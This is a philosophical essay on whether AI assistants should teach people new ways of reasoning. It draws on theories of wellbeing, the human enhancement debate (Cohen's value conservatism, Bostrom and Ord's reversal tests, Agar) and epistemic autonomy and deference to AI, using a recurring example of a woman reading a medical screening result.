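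Sobel also worries that such a superior adviser might see the actual person's ordinary life much as people now see life after severe brain damage, and might want it to end.

Connie Rosati questioned the adviser's authority in 1995. Information changes people, so an adviser who had taken in everything about every possible life would have a different character from the woman with the leaflet. The adviser's preferences might then reflect what she has become rather than what is good for the woman. Rosati also doubted that one adviser could appreciate every life, because some lives appeal only to people with particular traits and no one can have all those traits at once.

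Zhuang (2025) makes a related objection in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, using the example of David, who is miserable in a foreign country. He thinks of turning on the radio, which has only boring news, and doesn't know about a music festival near his flat. Would a fully informed David want him to go? If nobody can tell without first knowing that music is good for David, Railton's account seems circular. If the answer comes from David's present love of music, then what is good for him depends on his present state of mind, which Railton wanted to avoid. And if the informed David would love music but the actual David is indifferent to it, it's unclear why the actual David has any reason to go.

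Zhuang's circularity charge seems to me the weakest of these points, because a theory can be right about what makes something good for a person even if nobody can find out which things are good for them.

A defender of ideal advisers can also reply that the account can be useful without ranking every possible life, just as a definition of baldness can be useful without classifying every head. The woman lacks one base rate and a way of using it, and an adviser could supply both without having experienced many different lives. The objections are much stronger against an adviser whose whole outlook differs from hers.

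### Whether a person's good can leave her cold

Railton held that something is good in itself for a person only if it connects with what that person would find somewhat compelling or attractive, "at least if he were rational and aware" (quoted in Fanciullo, *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*). He thought any other view would give "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good".

Fanciullo illustrates the requirement with a woman called Ann. Her job feels tedious and meaningless, her family is manipulative, and her religion only shames her. Work, family and religion may be good for most people, but it would be absurd to insist that Ann's are good for her in themselves.

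Philosophers disagree about how strict the requirement should be. Dale Dorsey formulates a version on which something is good for a person only if she values it. Fanciullo thinks this is too strong, because babies and dogs can be well or badly off without being able to value anything. He also imagines someone who spends her life happily eating, dancing and reading but doesn't happen to value enjoyment. Her life surely goes better than one spent staring blankly at a wall. His weaker version requires only some positive feeling in connection with the good.

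Suppose an assistant teaches the woman a powerful way of reasoning that doesn't appeal to her at all. On either version, reasoning that way is not good for her in itself, though it could still be useful to her, as dentistry is. The requirement therefore limits what an ideal adviser may recommend as her ultimate good, but it doesn't rule out unfamiliar tools. The limit is fairly loose because Railton's wording refers to what would attract her if she were rational and aware, so the requirement also assumes some improvement in her.

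The same requirement limits what people who want to preserve ordinary reasoning can claim. If working out test results bores the woman and she would feel the same after reflection, nobody can insist that doing it is good for her in itself just because people have always had to do such things.

### Reason as part of human nature

Defenders of objective goods can hold that reasoning is good in itself without appealing to pleasure or desire. Aristotle gave the classic argument in the *Nicomachean Ethics*:

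1. The good of anything that has a function lies in performing it well, as a good flute player plays well.
2. Human beings have a function, which is the activity characteristic of them.
3. They share growth with plants and perception with animals, so their characteristic activity is a life guided by reason.
4. So the human good is the activity of reason, done well, over a complete life.

Critics reply that flute players have a function because they have a role to fill, and being human is not a role. They add that doing what is characteristic of our species may not be good for the person doing it. Even if Aristotle's argument succeeds, it supports reasoning *well*. He thought people acquire practical wisdom through upbringing and long experience, so he had no reason to prefer the untrained habits they start with.

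The third step is a poor basis for premise 3. The argument would be that the human good is whatever sets humans apart, and since machines now do a lot of reasoning, perhaps only the human way of reasoning still does. This has the odd result that the woman's good changes whenever machines improve. It is also a poor reading of Aristotle, who thought that the gods engage in contemplation too. Near the end of the *Ethics* he rejects the advice that humans should think only human thoughts, and urges them to live as far as they can by the best thing in them.

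Thomas Hurka's *Perfectionism* (1993) holds that a good life develops the properties essential to human beings as living things, whether or not those properties are unique to humans. They include physical capacities, theoretical reason (forming beliefs) and practical reason (forming and carrying out intentions). Hurka ranks knowledge partly by how general it is and how much else it explains. By that measure, the woman gains more if she understands why false alarms outnumber real cases when a condition is rare than if an assistant gives her ten correct risk figures, because she can then explain all ten figures and a fraud alert as well. The theory therefore gives her a reason to understand more, by any method she can master, but no reason to keep her current method. It does not cover a change so great that it would replace her human nature with another.

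Martha Nussbaum's capabilities approach supports educating people's reasoning, though at first it looks more favorable to keeping reasoning in its present form. She lists ten central capabilities that a just society should secure for everyone up to some threshold, so hers is a theory of what people are owed rather than a complete theory of wellbeing. One is practical reason, the ability to form a conception of the good and reflect critically on the plan of one's own life. Another is the ability to imagine, think and reason in a "truly human" way. By this Nussbaum means thinking cultivated by education, including literacy and basic mathematical and scientific training, rather than the thinking typical of the species. The counting lesson would fit easily in such an education.

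Nussbaum also distinguishes being able to do something from doing it. An adult who can work out her own risk but prefers to ask an assistant still has the capability, so she is better off than an adult who never learned how, even if both receive the same answer. On Nussbaum's view, it is therefore wrong for AI to leave people unable to direct their own lives, but people may still use unfamiliar methods.

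### Achievement and effort

People can keep an ability for years while rarely using it, so a defender of human thinking may want a reason for people to go on doing some of it. The best reason is the value of achievement. Keller (2004) compares Bill, who sets out to publish a novel and succeeds, with Steve, whose life goes well in other ways. Bill has the satisfaction of thinking "I did it", but Keller thinks the important difference is that Bill actually achieved his goal.

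Gwen Bradford develops the idea in *Achievement* (2015). On her account, an achievement has a product and a difficult process, meaning one that takes intense effort. The person must also bring about the product competently, with some understanding of what she is doing. The sleuth who dies with the wrong solution made the effort but didn't achieve a solution. Someone who copies the right solution from a machine has the product but didn't go through the difficult process. This remains true however good the machine is, because it can't achieve anything on the person's behalf. The argument that people should think for themselves because machines make mistakes, however, gets weaker as the machines improve.

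In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Bernard Suits described a utopia in which machines meet every need and computers hold the answers to every scientific question. He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer, for example, could carry the ball to the hole, but she accepts a less efficient method because that makes golf possible. By this definition, someone in the utopia who chooses to work out an answer he could look up is playing a game. Suits suggested that an ideal life might consist of playing games, but his hero, the Grasshopper, fears that most people would find life not worth living if they believed they were only playing.

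That fear is reasonable for some kinds of thinking. A person may enjoy a crossword even when the solution is on the next page, but a medical researcher may be discouraged to learn that a machine has already cured the disease she studies. Her effort is still valuable in Bradford's sense, but she also wanted her work to be needed.

Achievement must also be weighed against other goods. Nobody should withhold the 9 percent figure from a frightened patient so that she can work it out herself. Nor does the value of achievement make present habits especially valuable. Misreading the leaflet takes the woman no effort, so she achieves nothing by it, while learning to count cases is at least a small achievement. If AI makes old problems easy, people can take on harder ones, as chess players do after studying with an engine that none of them can beat.

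### Taking part

Tasioulas counts achievement as an element of wellbeing, along with understanding, friendship and play, and he doubts that a single scale can rank them. Some choices have no best answer. For example, teaching might suit a person better than surgery but no better than several other careers. He thinks there may be good reason to leave such decisions to people, because they express and develop their characters by choosing.

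Tasioulas thinks that when a question has a correct answer, whether a human needs to find it depends on the case. In cancer diagnosis, accuracy may be all-important, and it may hardly matter whether a doctor or an AI tool provides it. In criminal sentencing, he thinks we would lose something by using a robot judge, even if it were less biased than a human one. The machine does not share in human solidarity, and citizens cannot hold it accountable as they can a human judge. This argument is mainly about what citizens owe one another, and it may not persuade a defendant who expects a prejudiced judge.

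Tasioulas's argument about work concerns wellbeing more directly. If AI eliminates many jobs, a basic income could replace the wages, but he thinks receiving money passively would hardly be enough unless other activities, such as art, friendship, play or religion, could soon give most people the fulfilment that work provides. Otherwise, he would want AI to make work more challenging and less repetitive instead of replacing it. Such work would change how people think, so he is defending their participation in work rather than their present habits of thought.

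How likely the woman is to be ill has a correct answer, and Tasioulas's view doesn't require her to calculate it without help. But whether she should have more tests now or wait six months depends partly on how she weighs a small risk against pain, worry and her plans for the year, and more than one choice may be reasonable. Even if an assistant could set out the options more clearly than she could, she would still have a reason to choose between them herself.

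## Arguments for keeping human thinking as it is

The main theories of wellbeing give people reasons to think, and to think well, but little reason to keep thinking exactly as they do now. So anyone who defends premise 3, the claim that what matters in people's reasoning is its present form, needs other arguments. The best ones come from the debate about human enhancement, where philosophers mostly had drugs and genetic engineering in mind. An AI assistant changes people's thinking by talking to them, and some of the arguments apply to that much better than others.

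### Existing value

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things, even when people could replace them with something more valuable. (He is not the L. Jonathan Cohen who defended ordinary intuition.) Applied to reasoning, his view gives this argument:

1. If something valuable exists, people have a reason to keep it, even if they could replace it with something better.
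2. People's present ways of reasoning are valuable things that exist.
3. An AI system that teaches people to reason differently replaces those ways of reasoning.
4. So there is a reason for AI not to do this, even if the new ways are better.

*Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates the first premise with a case in which Michelangelo could carve an even finer statue, of Eve, but only by destroying his David for the material. On Cohen's view, he should keep David, because people should value that particular statue and not just the amount of beauty in it. A thing can also matter because of someone's relation to it, so a bride may keep the dress she married in even though she could easily buy a better one.

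Cohen thought human beings were worth preserving both because they are valuable creatures and because "they are us". He would not even remove all their bad traits, such as envy, because he saw these as part of the whole that people cherish. Pugh and colleagues point out that this view doesn't require human nature to be especially good. If people had evolved a different nature, the view would imply keeping that one instead.

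At most, the argument supports a presumption in favor of keeping human thinking as it is, because other values can outweigh the reason to keep something, and Cohen held that justice always does.

Its second premise is harder to defend. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, counts practices and traditions among the things people may have reason to keep, so a way of reasoning could qualify. But the woman's misreading of her test result has no value in itself, and she isn't attached to it, because she didn't know she had made it. Suppose instead that she and her sister have talked through every medical decision since their mother fell ill, comparing stories about people they know. An assistant could lead them to a better decision in a tenth of the time. The sisters would still have a reason to keep talking that doesn't depend on how accurate their conversations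 are.

Philosophers explain this sort of reason in different ways. Quigley's *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (2024) traces it to psychological attachment, which is painful to break and which people also form to things of fairly neutral value. Sass's *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) argues that someone who judges actions only by their consequences can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as a value. On either account, the sisters' conversations qualify because of a particular history or attachment. It is much less clear that "human reasoning" in general does. Pugh and colleagues raise a similar problem about human nature, which exists only in actual people, so it's unclear how the argument could cover people not yet born. The argument is stronger when it is about practices, as the stewardship argument about mathematics is,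 because a practice can outlast the people who take part in it.

The third premise treats all change as replacement. A man replaces his wife if he leaves her for someone more charming, but not if he helps her overcome a fear of flying. Cohen himself wanted All Souls, his Oxford college, to remain "what (but not therefore exactly *as*) it is". Electric lighting did not harm the college, but a glass tower in the middle of the main quad would. Pugh and colleagues call the harmless kind of change "organic", meaning that it keeps a thing's form, function and history continuous, though they admit that the idea is hard to define.

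The counting lesson seems organic in this sense. The woman still thinks about her result and rings her sister, and they now have a better number to discuss. If an assistant made the decision for her and the sisters stopped talking about such things, it would have replaced part of how they reason. Cohen's argument is therefore a stronger objection to AI that does people's thinking for them than to AI that teaches them a new way to do it.

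### Human nature

Another argument is that human nature supports something too important to lose, and that because reasoning is part of human nature, changing how people reason risks that loss. The argument's best-known defenders were writing about biotechnology, and they disagree about what would be lost.

Francis Fukuyama argues in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that engineering some people to be different might remove the basis for treating everyone as equal in dignity. He defines human nature as the behaviour and characteristics typical of the species that come from genes rather than environment. He thinks people have equal rights because they share this nature, and that no single trait, such as reason or language, could support those rights alone.

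Fukuyama's argument is hard to extend to AI because of how he defines human nature. The habit of misreading percentages comes from leaflets and schooling, so it falls outside his definition, and a lesson in counting doesn't change anyone's genes. A similar worry about equality could arise if only some people had good AI tutors, but that would be an objection to unequal access.

In *The Case against Perfection* (2007), Michael Sandel argues that people should see their talents as gifts that they did not wholly earn and should not try to control completely. He thinks the drive to master everything about oneself or one's children makes people less humble and weakens their sense that the talented owe something to the unlucky. But Sandel allows parents to develop a child's gifts as well as accept them, so his argument wouldn't forbid the counting lesson. It applies better to an assistant that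 monitors everything a person says and corrects each lapse in her logic, because she might come to see her own mind as something that always needs fixing.

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), Jürgen Habermas worries that a person whose parents chose her genes may be unable to see herself as the sole author of her life, or as the equal of the people who designed her. A child can grow up to reject the values her parents taught her. But if they chose her genes to give her a talent for music, she can refuse to play, but she can't argue with the choice or undo it.

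Most of what an assistant teaches an adult is closer to upbringing than to genetic design. An adult who is taught a counting method, for example, can check it on paper and reject it. The comparison with genetic design is more plausible when the assistant shapes a child's thinking before the child can object, or shapes an adult's thinking in ways the adult can't detect.

Allen Buchanan's reply, in *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), applies to any appeal to human nature. Human nature includes cruelty and hostility to strangers as well as sympathy and curiosity, so being part of human nature doesn't show that a trait is worth keeping. People have to judge the trait on other grounds.

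Cohen's remark about envy suggests that the good and bad traits can't be separated. But whether they can is a factual question, and Buchanan sees no reason to assume that changing one part of human nature always damages the rest. The woman can stop confusing two percentages without becoming less sympathetic. It may be less clear whether deeper habits can be changed without such a loss.

### Caution about hidden functions

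Some habits may be useful in ways nobody has noticed. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives an example in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Bitter cassava, a root that many people in the Amazon eat, contains cyanide. The Tukano people of Colombia grate and wash it, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for days before baking them. Someone who found this tedious could just boil the roots until they no longer tasted bitter. They might feel well afterwards, but would risk being poisoned over years. The full procedure protects the cooks even if they don't know about this risk.

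The corresponding argument about reasoning goes like this:

1. Habits that have survived a long process of selection often have useful effects that nobody understands.
2. Ordinary human reasoning consists largely of such habits.
3. So people who change it risk losing something useful, even when the change looks like an improvement.

Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg accept part of this argument in "The Wisdom of Nature" (2009) and explain when it holds. They propose that anyone who wants to enhance a human trait should first ask why people have not already evolved that way. They describe three kinds of good answer:

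- Conditions have changed, so a trait that once paid its way no longer does.
- Evolution favours whatever leaves more descendants, which is not always what people value.
- Evolution could not produce the improvement, or has not had time to.

If none of these answers is available, the proposed improvement probably has a hidden cost.

The counting method passes easily. Our distant ancestors did not have to interpret percentages, and evolution could not have given them a table of disease rates. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, similarly doubt that evolution has fixed human cognitive ability at the best level for modern life. They compare it with the taste for sugar, which helped people when food was scarce but harms them when sweets are always available. They trust evolution more on the size of the heart relative to the body, because the heart's function has not changed.

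Many people refuse to act on a clever argument for a shocking conclusion even when they can't find the flaw in it. This habit may protect them from anyone who argues better than they do, though a tutor that valued consistency would count it as an error. The protection is more valuable now that persuasive machines are common, and not being fooled benefits people themselves as well as helping them pass on their genes. The habit can also make people resist sound moral reforms, but anyone who wants to train it away should have to explain what would protect people instead.

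In *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, Janhonen extends this caution to status quo bias, suggesting that such inclinations probably have some lasting adaptive value. That may be true, but the taste for sugar was also adaptive, and it can now lead people to eat too much. Janhonen's suggestion is a reason to investigate the preference for existing arrangements, but not yet to follow it.

Many habits of reasoning are also learned rather than evolved, and their survival is weaker evidence that they work. The cassava procedure lasted because it worked, but customs can also last because powerful people benefit from them or because nobody has tried anything else. Mistaken habits such as the gambler's fallacy have lasted too. So the argument from caution is a good reason to test a change before spreading it widely, and its strength depends on how much people know about the habit.

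### Identity and shared life

Nicholas Agar's argument depends on how far a change goes. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2013), he distinguishes moderate enhancement, which improves people's abilities to levels within or close to what is now possible for human beings, from radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond that. He accepts a good deal of moderate enhancement. His case against the radical kind is roughly this:

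1. Much of what people value in their lives consists of human experiences and achievements, and of relationships with people who can understand these from the inside.
2. Radical enhancement would give someone abilities and experiences so remote from human ones that she would lose much of this.
3. What she gained might be good for the being she became, but it need not be good by the standards that she now has reason to care about.
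4. So people have good reason to refuse radical enhancement, even if the result would be more capable than they are.

Learning to count cases is a moderate change, since plenty of people already do it. A radical change would let the woman take in hundreds of medical variables at once and see her risk as directly as other people see that a glass is full. She would be right more often, but her sister could no longer follow her thinking and might not understand her decisions even when they were explained. This is not an argument against her consulting a machine that does the same calculation, because she could use the answer without becoming a different kind of thinker.

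In "Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up" (2008), Bostrom argues, against this view, that some posthuman lives would be very good and that becoming posthuman could be good for people alive now. By "posthuman" he means having at least one general capacity, for healthy life, thought or emotion, far beyond what any current human could reach without new technology. He asks readers to imagine changing in stages, so that they hear more in music, remember what they read, understand their friends better and live long enough to finish their projects. Each stage seems welcome, and if people keep their memories and main concerns, he sees no point at which they must stop being themselves.

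His title suggests a comparison with childhood that Bostrom and Ord also make. Children's minds change enormously as they mature, and almost nobody thinks growing up is bad for them. A six-year-old can't appreciate most of what adults value, so her indifference to it is poor evidence that adulthood would be bad for her. Adults may be equally bad at judging whether a posthuman life would be good for them.

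The comparison answers the claim that a great change in someone's mind must be bad for her, but it is less convincing about her relationships. Children grow up among adults who were once children themselves, can tell them what to expect and will be able to talk to them when they get there. Nobody can yet do this for someone becoming posthuman. The woman would lose most of the people who now understand her if she changed alone, though the loss would be much smaller if her family and friends changed with her. Bostrom's stages also show that a change can be welcome at every step, but not that people at the beginning have a reason to want the end result. Someone who loves her present work and friends may reasonably not want to outgrow them.

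Neither side gives much support to keeping human thinking exactly as it is. Agar would let people improve their thinking within a wide human range, and most help from an AI assistant would fall within that range.

### Thinking as a set of tasks

These arguments all assume that people know what they are comparing when they call one way of thinking better than another. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to the common practice of comparing humans and AI by task performance alone. She describes asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio in 2023 how a system without empathy or conscious self-reflection could count as superhuman just because it solved problems faster. Bengio's website defined superhuman AI as a system that outperforms humans on "a vast array of tasks". OpenAI's charter similarly defines artificial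 general intelligence by performance at "economically valuable work".

Vallor thinks these definitions leave out most of human intelligence, including playing with a child or making art for no particular purpose. She thinks "superhuman" should mean having human qualities to a greater degree. People don't call an aeroplane superhuman, although it is faster than any runner. She fears that people who get used to calling AI superhuman will come to see themselves as slow, inefficient machines.

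But a definition of what a machine can do need not imply anything about people. A hospital can rank scanners by accuracy without believing that a doctor is only a scanner. Vallor's fear depends on the further claim that people come to understand themselves in the terms they use for machines. Her evidence is that when she tells audiences that ChatGPT only generates expected patterns of language, someone is likely to reply, "But so are we." This is suggestive, but it doesn't show how common the attitude is or whether AI caused it.

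Her complaint also doesn't favour leaving human thinking alone. She thinks many schools now train children to give the expected answers to test questions, and she wants that to stop. She would also happily let AI take over tax forms. But she gives people who want to protect human thinking a reason to distrust any single score for it. A score for the accuracy of the woman's estimate, for instance, would leave out her choice about further tests.

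### The reversal tests

People who defend present ways of thinking may be relying on status quo bias rather than a good argument. De Brigard suspected the same bias in people who refuse the experience machine. The evidence for this bias is fairly strong. Bostrom and Ord cite a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Each group chose among six combinations of reliability and price, including the one they already had. In the more reliable group, 60.2 percent chose their own combination and 5.7 percent chose the other group's, which was cheaper and less reliable. In the less reliable group, 58.3 percent chose their own and 5.8 percent chose the more reliable group's.

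Bostrom and Ord's *reversal test* checks for status quo bias. Someone who thinks that increasing something would have bad consequences overall should ask whether decreasing it would be bad too. If she thinks so, she has to explain why the present level can't be improved on. When a quantity could take many values, there are usually only a few from which a small move in either direction makes things worse, so it would be surprising if the present level happened to be one of them.

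Bostrom and Ord apply the test to intelligence, but it also works for a particular reasoning skill. Suppose the average adult gets 40 out of 100 problems like the screening one right, and a free AI tutor would raise this to 60. A critic thinks the change would do more harm than good. Lowering the score to 20 would surely be bad, since more people would have needless operations or miss treatment they need. So the critic has to explain why 40 is better than both 20 and 60. Bostrom and Ord consider four ways to answer this kind of challenge.

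- *Evolution* might have set the level correctly. But screening leaflets are far too recent for that.
- *The costs of changing* might exceed the benefits. People would spend time on lessons and would misapply the method for a while, but they would pay these costs once and keep the skill.
- *The risk* might be too great. People who can handle one kind of number might become overconfident about others. But a change can have unexpected benefits as well as unexpected harms, so uncertainty alone doesn't favour either side.
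- *The benefit might go to someone else*, if the change were so great that it turned people into different people. A lesson in counting won't do that.

None of these answers seems good enough to defend 40. But the test doesn't always favour change. If everyone became four inches taller, they would need new clothes, cars and doorways and might gain nothing, so the cost of changing would be a good reason to stay the same height. The test also doesn't challenge someone who would welcome the opposite change. Bostrom and Ord think Sandel may pass it because he seems to want parents to have less influence over their children's traits than they have now.

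Their *double reversal test* goes further. Suppose a spreading illness dulls people's judgement and is about to lower the average score from 40 to 20. The AI tutor teaches everyone the counting method, which exactly offsets the damage and keeps the average at 40. Almost everyone would be glad of the tutor. When the illness wears off years later, people still know the method, so their average score will rise to 60 unless someone makes them forget it. Should anyone make them forget?

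It would be absurd to stop people from reaching 60 after the illness. But if it's good to let them reach 60 then, it seems equally good to let them reach it without the illness, by giving them the tutor now. "The status quo" can mean the present score, which the tutor preserves during the illness. It can also mean what happens if nobody intervenes, which after the illness is a higher score. Someone who accepts the tutor during the illness and leaves people alone afterwards has preferred the status quo both times, and people's scores have still improved.

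The four answers are much weaker against this version. If costs or risks made a score of 60 worse than 40, they would presumably also be a reason to make people forget the method, and hardly anyone would accept that.

### What the tests leave open

The tests work best when a change raises or lowers some quantity, but many changes in thinking don't. Suppose an assistant taught jurors to rely on statistics about similar cases instead of witnesses' stories. This change has no opposite, so the critic has nothing to reverse. A defender of the tests could choose a scale, such as the share of correct verdicts, but that would leave out other things people want from a trial, such as a hearing for the defendant. Vallor's suspicion of task scores applies to such a scale.

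Bostrom and Ord also limit their claims to whether the consequences of a change would be good. The change could still be wrong for another reason, for example because the tutor taught people who had refused lessons. They add that the verdict is less definite for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a peak. The test therefore can't settle the dispute between Agar and Bostrom about radical enhancement. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they overlook a way for defenders of the status quo to meet its burden of proof.

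Cohen's argument from existing value is a harder case. The blog essay *Against Conservatism About Value* calls his kind of principle a direct theoretical embodiment of status quo bias. Cohen's defence was that Bostrom and Ord discuss only consequences, while he was not claiming that people should maximise good consequences. Nebel doesn't think this is enough, because doing what one has reason to do may itself make an outcome better. He offers the better defence that the reversal test leaves room for anyone with a good reason to prefer the present state, and that Cohen's principle supplies one. If a change in either direction would destroy something valuable that already exists, that loss counts against both.

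The double reversal test doesn't refute Cohen either. Before the illness, his principle gave people a reason to keep whatever valuable habits they had. By the time the illness has passed, they have used the counting method for years, so the same principle gives them a reason to keep it. These judgements are consistent, because on Cohen's view what people have reason to keep depends on what they already have. Bostrom and Ord assume that the same outcome is equally good however people reach it, and a follower of Cohen can deny that.

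Cohen's principle doesn't favour keeping everything, as a mere preference for the familiar would. This counts against the suspicion that people find it attractive only because they are biased. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to switch Britain to driving on the right, with no accidents, expense or confusion. Many people would see no reason to refuse, because driving on the left has no value of its own. Far fewer would think that Job, in the Bible, lost nothing because God gave him new children after the first ones died. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) likewise bases the reason to conserve some things on their own properties rather than on the status quo as such.

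Nebel calls this a partial rescue, because the benefits of a change can still outweigh the reason to keep what exists. The argument also applies only to habits that have some value. It supports keeping the sisters' habit of talking over their decisions, even when an assistant could decide better, but not the habit of misreading the leaflet.

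## Thinking for oneself while relying on machines

Someone who sees no special value in present habits of thought may still want to think for herself. Philosophers call this *epistemic autonomy*, which means governing one's own beliefs and inquiries, and it suggests another argument for leaving human reasoning alone:

1. People should govern their own beliefs and inquiries.
2. If AI changes how people reason, they no longer fully govern their own beliefs.
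3. So AI should leave their reasoning as it is.

Whether the second step is true depends on what it takes to govern one's own beliefs. If that meant relying on nobody else, people would have lost their autonomy long before AI existed.

### Relying on nobody

In *What is Enlightenment?* (1784), Kant gave the motto of enlightenment as "Have courage to use your own reason!" He complained that many people who can think for themselves let others do it for them, out of laziness and cowardice. His examples were relying on a book for understanding, a pastor for conscience and a physician for decisions about diet, and people can now rely on an AI assistant for something like all three.

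Kant was complaining about people who don't use their own understanding, which doesn't mean that nobody should ever take another person's word. Some definitions of autonomy do rule that out. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on the subject, Matheson and Lougheed quote the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker's description of someone who accepts only what she has found out with her own faculties. Fricker thought that any human being who tried to live that way would be paranoid, badly lacking in mental ability or deeply incoherent. Even the woman with the positive test, who can work out her own risk with the counting method, has to rely on a disease rate and error rates that other people measured.

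The philosopher Linda Zagzebski calls this kind of self-reliance *extreme epistemic egoism*. A *weak* egoist takes other people's word, and thinks she ought to, but only when she has her own evidence that they are reliable. Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026) reject both views in *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*.

Zagzebski points out that the weak version holds other people to a standard that nobody applies to herself. A person can't show that her memory is reliable without relying on it, so she starts by trusting it without evidence. Other people's faculties are much like hers, so it's hard to see why she should need evidence before trusting them. This reply works less well for machines. A language model is not built like a human mind, and she has no reason to assume that it goes wrong in the ways she does, so it seems fair to ask for evidence before trusting one.

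### Autonomy in degrees

Bracker and van Woudenberg treat autonomy as a set of features that a person can have to a greater or lesser degree:

- working things out for herself;
- trusting others for good reasons;
- forming beliefs without bypassing her own competences;
- believing conscientiously, which roughly means taking care to get at the truth.

They imagine Agnes, who uses Grammarly, a program that corrects writing. She has very little autonomy in using it when she is nine, but a lot when she is a professional editor, because by then she has the skill to judge its suggestions. They also warn of "autonomy self-deception", in which people keep believing they are competent while becoming dependent on a tool.

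If the woman takes her doctor's word that her risk is 9 percent, she scores low on the first feature but may score well on the others. Someone who does his own research on vaccines and believes the first video he finds scores higher on the first feature and worse on the rest. The features don't produce a single ranking unless someone weights them, but most people would say the woman governs her beliefs better.

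She could govern them well and still be wrong, for example if the hospital had misreported the test's error rate. So autonomy is different from being right. It is also different from keeping one's present habits, which a person may never have examined. The woman picked up her way of reading percentages from leaflets. If she examines it, sees the mistake and learns to count cases, she has changed the habit by governing her own thinking.

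Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, divide autonomy differently. They study people, such as doctors and financial advisers, who use AI to support their decisions, and ask how autonomous a person is within one area of skill. Autonomy within an area requires *skilled competence*, the ability to make informed judgements in that area, and *authenticity*, which means the values guiding those judgements are the person's own.

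On this account, competence includes knowing when to doubt a tool. Anyone can see that a shovel has broken, and a radiologist can see that a patient in an MRI scanner has stopped holding his breath. But an AI system often looks the same whether it is right or wrong, so its user gets no signal to stop and think. She may also lose skills through lack of practice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) likewise lists gradual changes in autonomy and skill among the effects of relying too much on language models.

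Buijsman and colleagues find that current techniques for explaining an AI system's output haven't helped users tell good outputs from bad ones. They prefer warning users when a case is unlike the ones the system learned from, and dividing the work differently. In one breast-screening trial, a radiologist and an AI system examined the same patients independently, and either could send a patient for more tests. The radiologist kept practising all her skills because her job wasn't to correct the system.

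Authenticity is harder to check. Values change throughout life, and Buijsman and colleagues don't want to prevent that. They propose that, at a minimum, a person must be able to notice a change, because otherwise she can't judge whether it fits her deeper commitments. Suppose the assistant always discusses survival first and pain last. After a year, the woman might care less about pain without ever having thought about the change. She would have lost some autonomy even if every fact the assistant gave her was correct.

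### When to take someone's word

*Deference* means believing something because a more reliable source says so. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) begins with the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition of authority. Under this definition, a source is an authority for a person on some subject if it is much better placed than she is to answer her questions about it, it is able and prepared to help her, and she correctly believes this. Some philosophers think an authority must also have beliefs, which would probably exclude AI. Rico Hauswald argues that a machine can still fill the role, and Lange agrees.

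Zagzebski holds that an authority's view should replace a person's own reasons for or against a belief, rather than be added to them. This is called *preemption*, and the main argument for it is based on track records. If the authority is right more often than the person, she will be right most often by believing what it says without weighing in her own opinion.

Suppose an assistant correctly answers 95 out of 100 yes-or-no medical questions, the woman gets 60 right on her own, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average, the 100 questions divide up like this:

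| | Woman right | Woman wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right | 57 | 38 |
| Assistant wrong | 3 | 2 |

She and the assistant disagree on 41 questions. She gets 95 right if she always follows the assistant, and about 78 if she tosses a coin whenever they disagree.

Jäger, Jennifer Lackey and others defend the rival view that she should base her belief on her *total evidence*. The authority's word is a strong reason, but she adds it to the reasons she already has. The assistant is right in 38 of the 41 disagreements, so if she weighs the evidence properly, she will side with the assistant every time and still get 95 right.

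The two views differ in how confident they make her. When she and the assistant agree, their answer is right 97 percent of the time. When they disagree, the assistant is right 93 percent of the time. If she ignored her own opinion, she'd be 95 percent confident in every answer and wouldn't know which ones most needed checking. The track-record argument is therefore an objection only to weighing evidence badly. Many people do weigh it badly, though, and someone who knows that she overrates her own hunches might do better with Zagzebski's simpler rule.

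The woman may also know something the assistant doesn't, such as that she has had symptoms for a month. That could help her notice when it gives one of its few wrong answers.

### Deferring to an opaque machine

Lange thinks the usual objections to preemption become stronger when the authority is a machine whose workings nobody can follow. Users impressed by its record may assume it has already considered everything they know. It may show none of the hesitation or confusion that would make them doubt a human expert. And if the machine gives only a verdict, a doctor who discards her own reasons has no others to replace them.

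He recommends deferring to a reliable system by default, but withholding or reconsidering that deference in any of four situations:

- The question is outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence that it is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees with it.
- The user has reasons of her own that it plausibly hasn't considered.

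The woman's symptoms would be a reason of the last kind. She could tell the assistant about them and ask again, which Lange allows, or ask her doctor.

Lange presents his rule as a total evidence view, but it is closer to Zagzebski's than he suggests. If none of the four exceptions applies, the user defers, and her weaker reasons make no difference. That may be an advantage, because applying four exceptions is easier than calculating how much weight everything deserves. But the user also needs to know where the system has proved reliable and what mistakes it tends to make. Lange accepts that few current systems would meet his standards, though he thinks some medical imaging tools come close.

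Many chatbots now show a chain of reasoning before they answer, which could make them less opaque. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that displayed reasoning can also make users see a chatbot as humanlike and as a superior thinker, so that they defer to it more. The display helps users only if they can check the steps and the steps reflect how the system reached its answer.

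Arguing with the chatbot may not help much either. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) observes that earlier research on users' deference did not address how models respond when users disagree. If an assistant gives in to every objection, the woman cannot tell from its agreement whether her objection was good.

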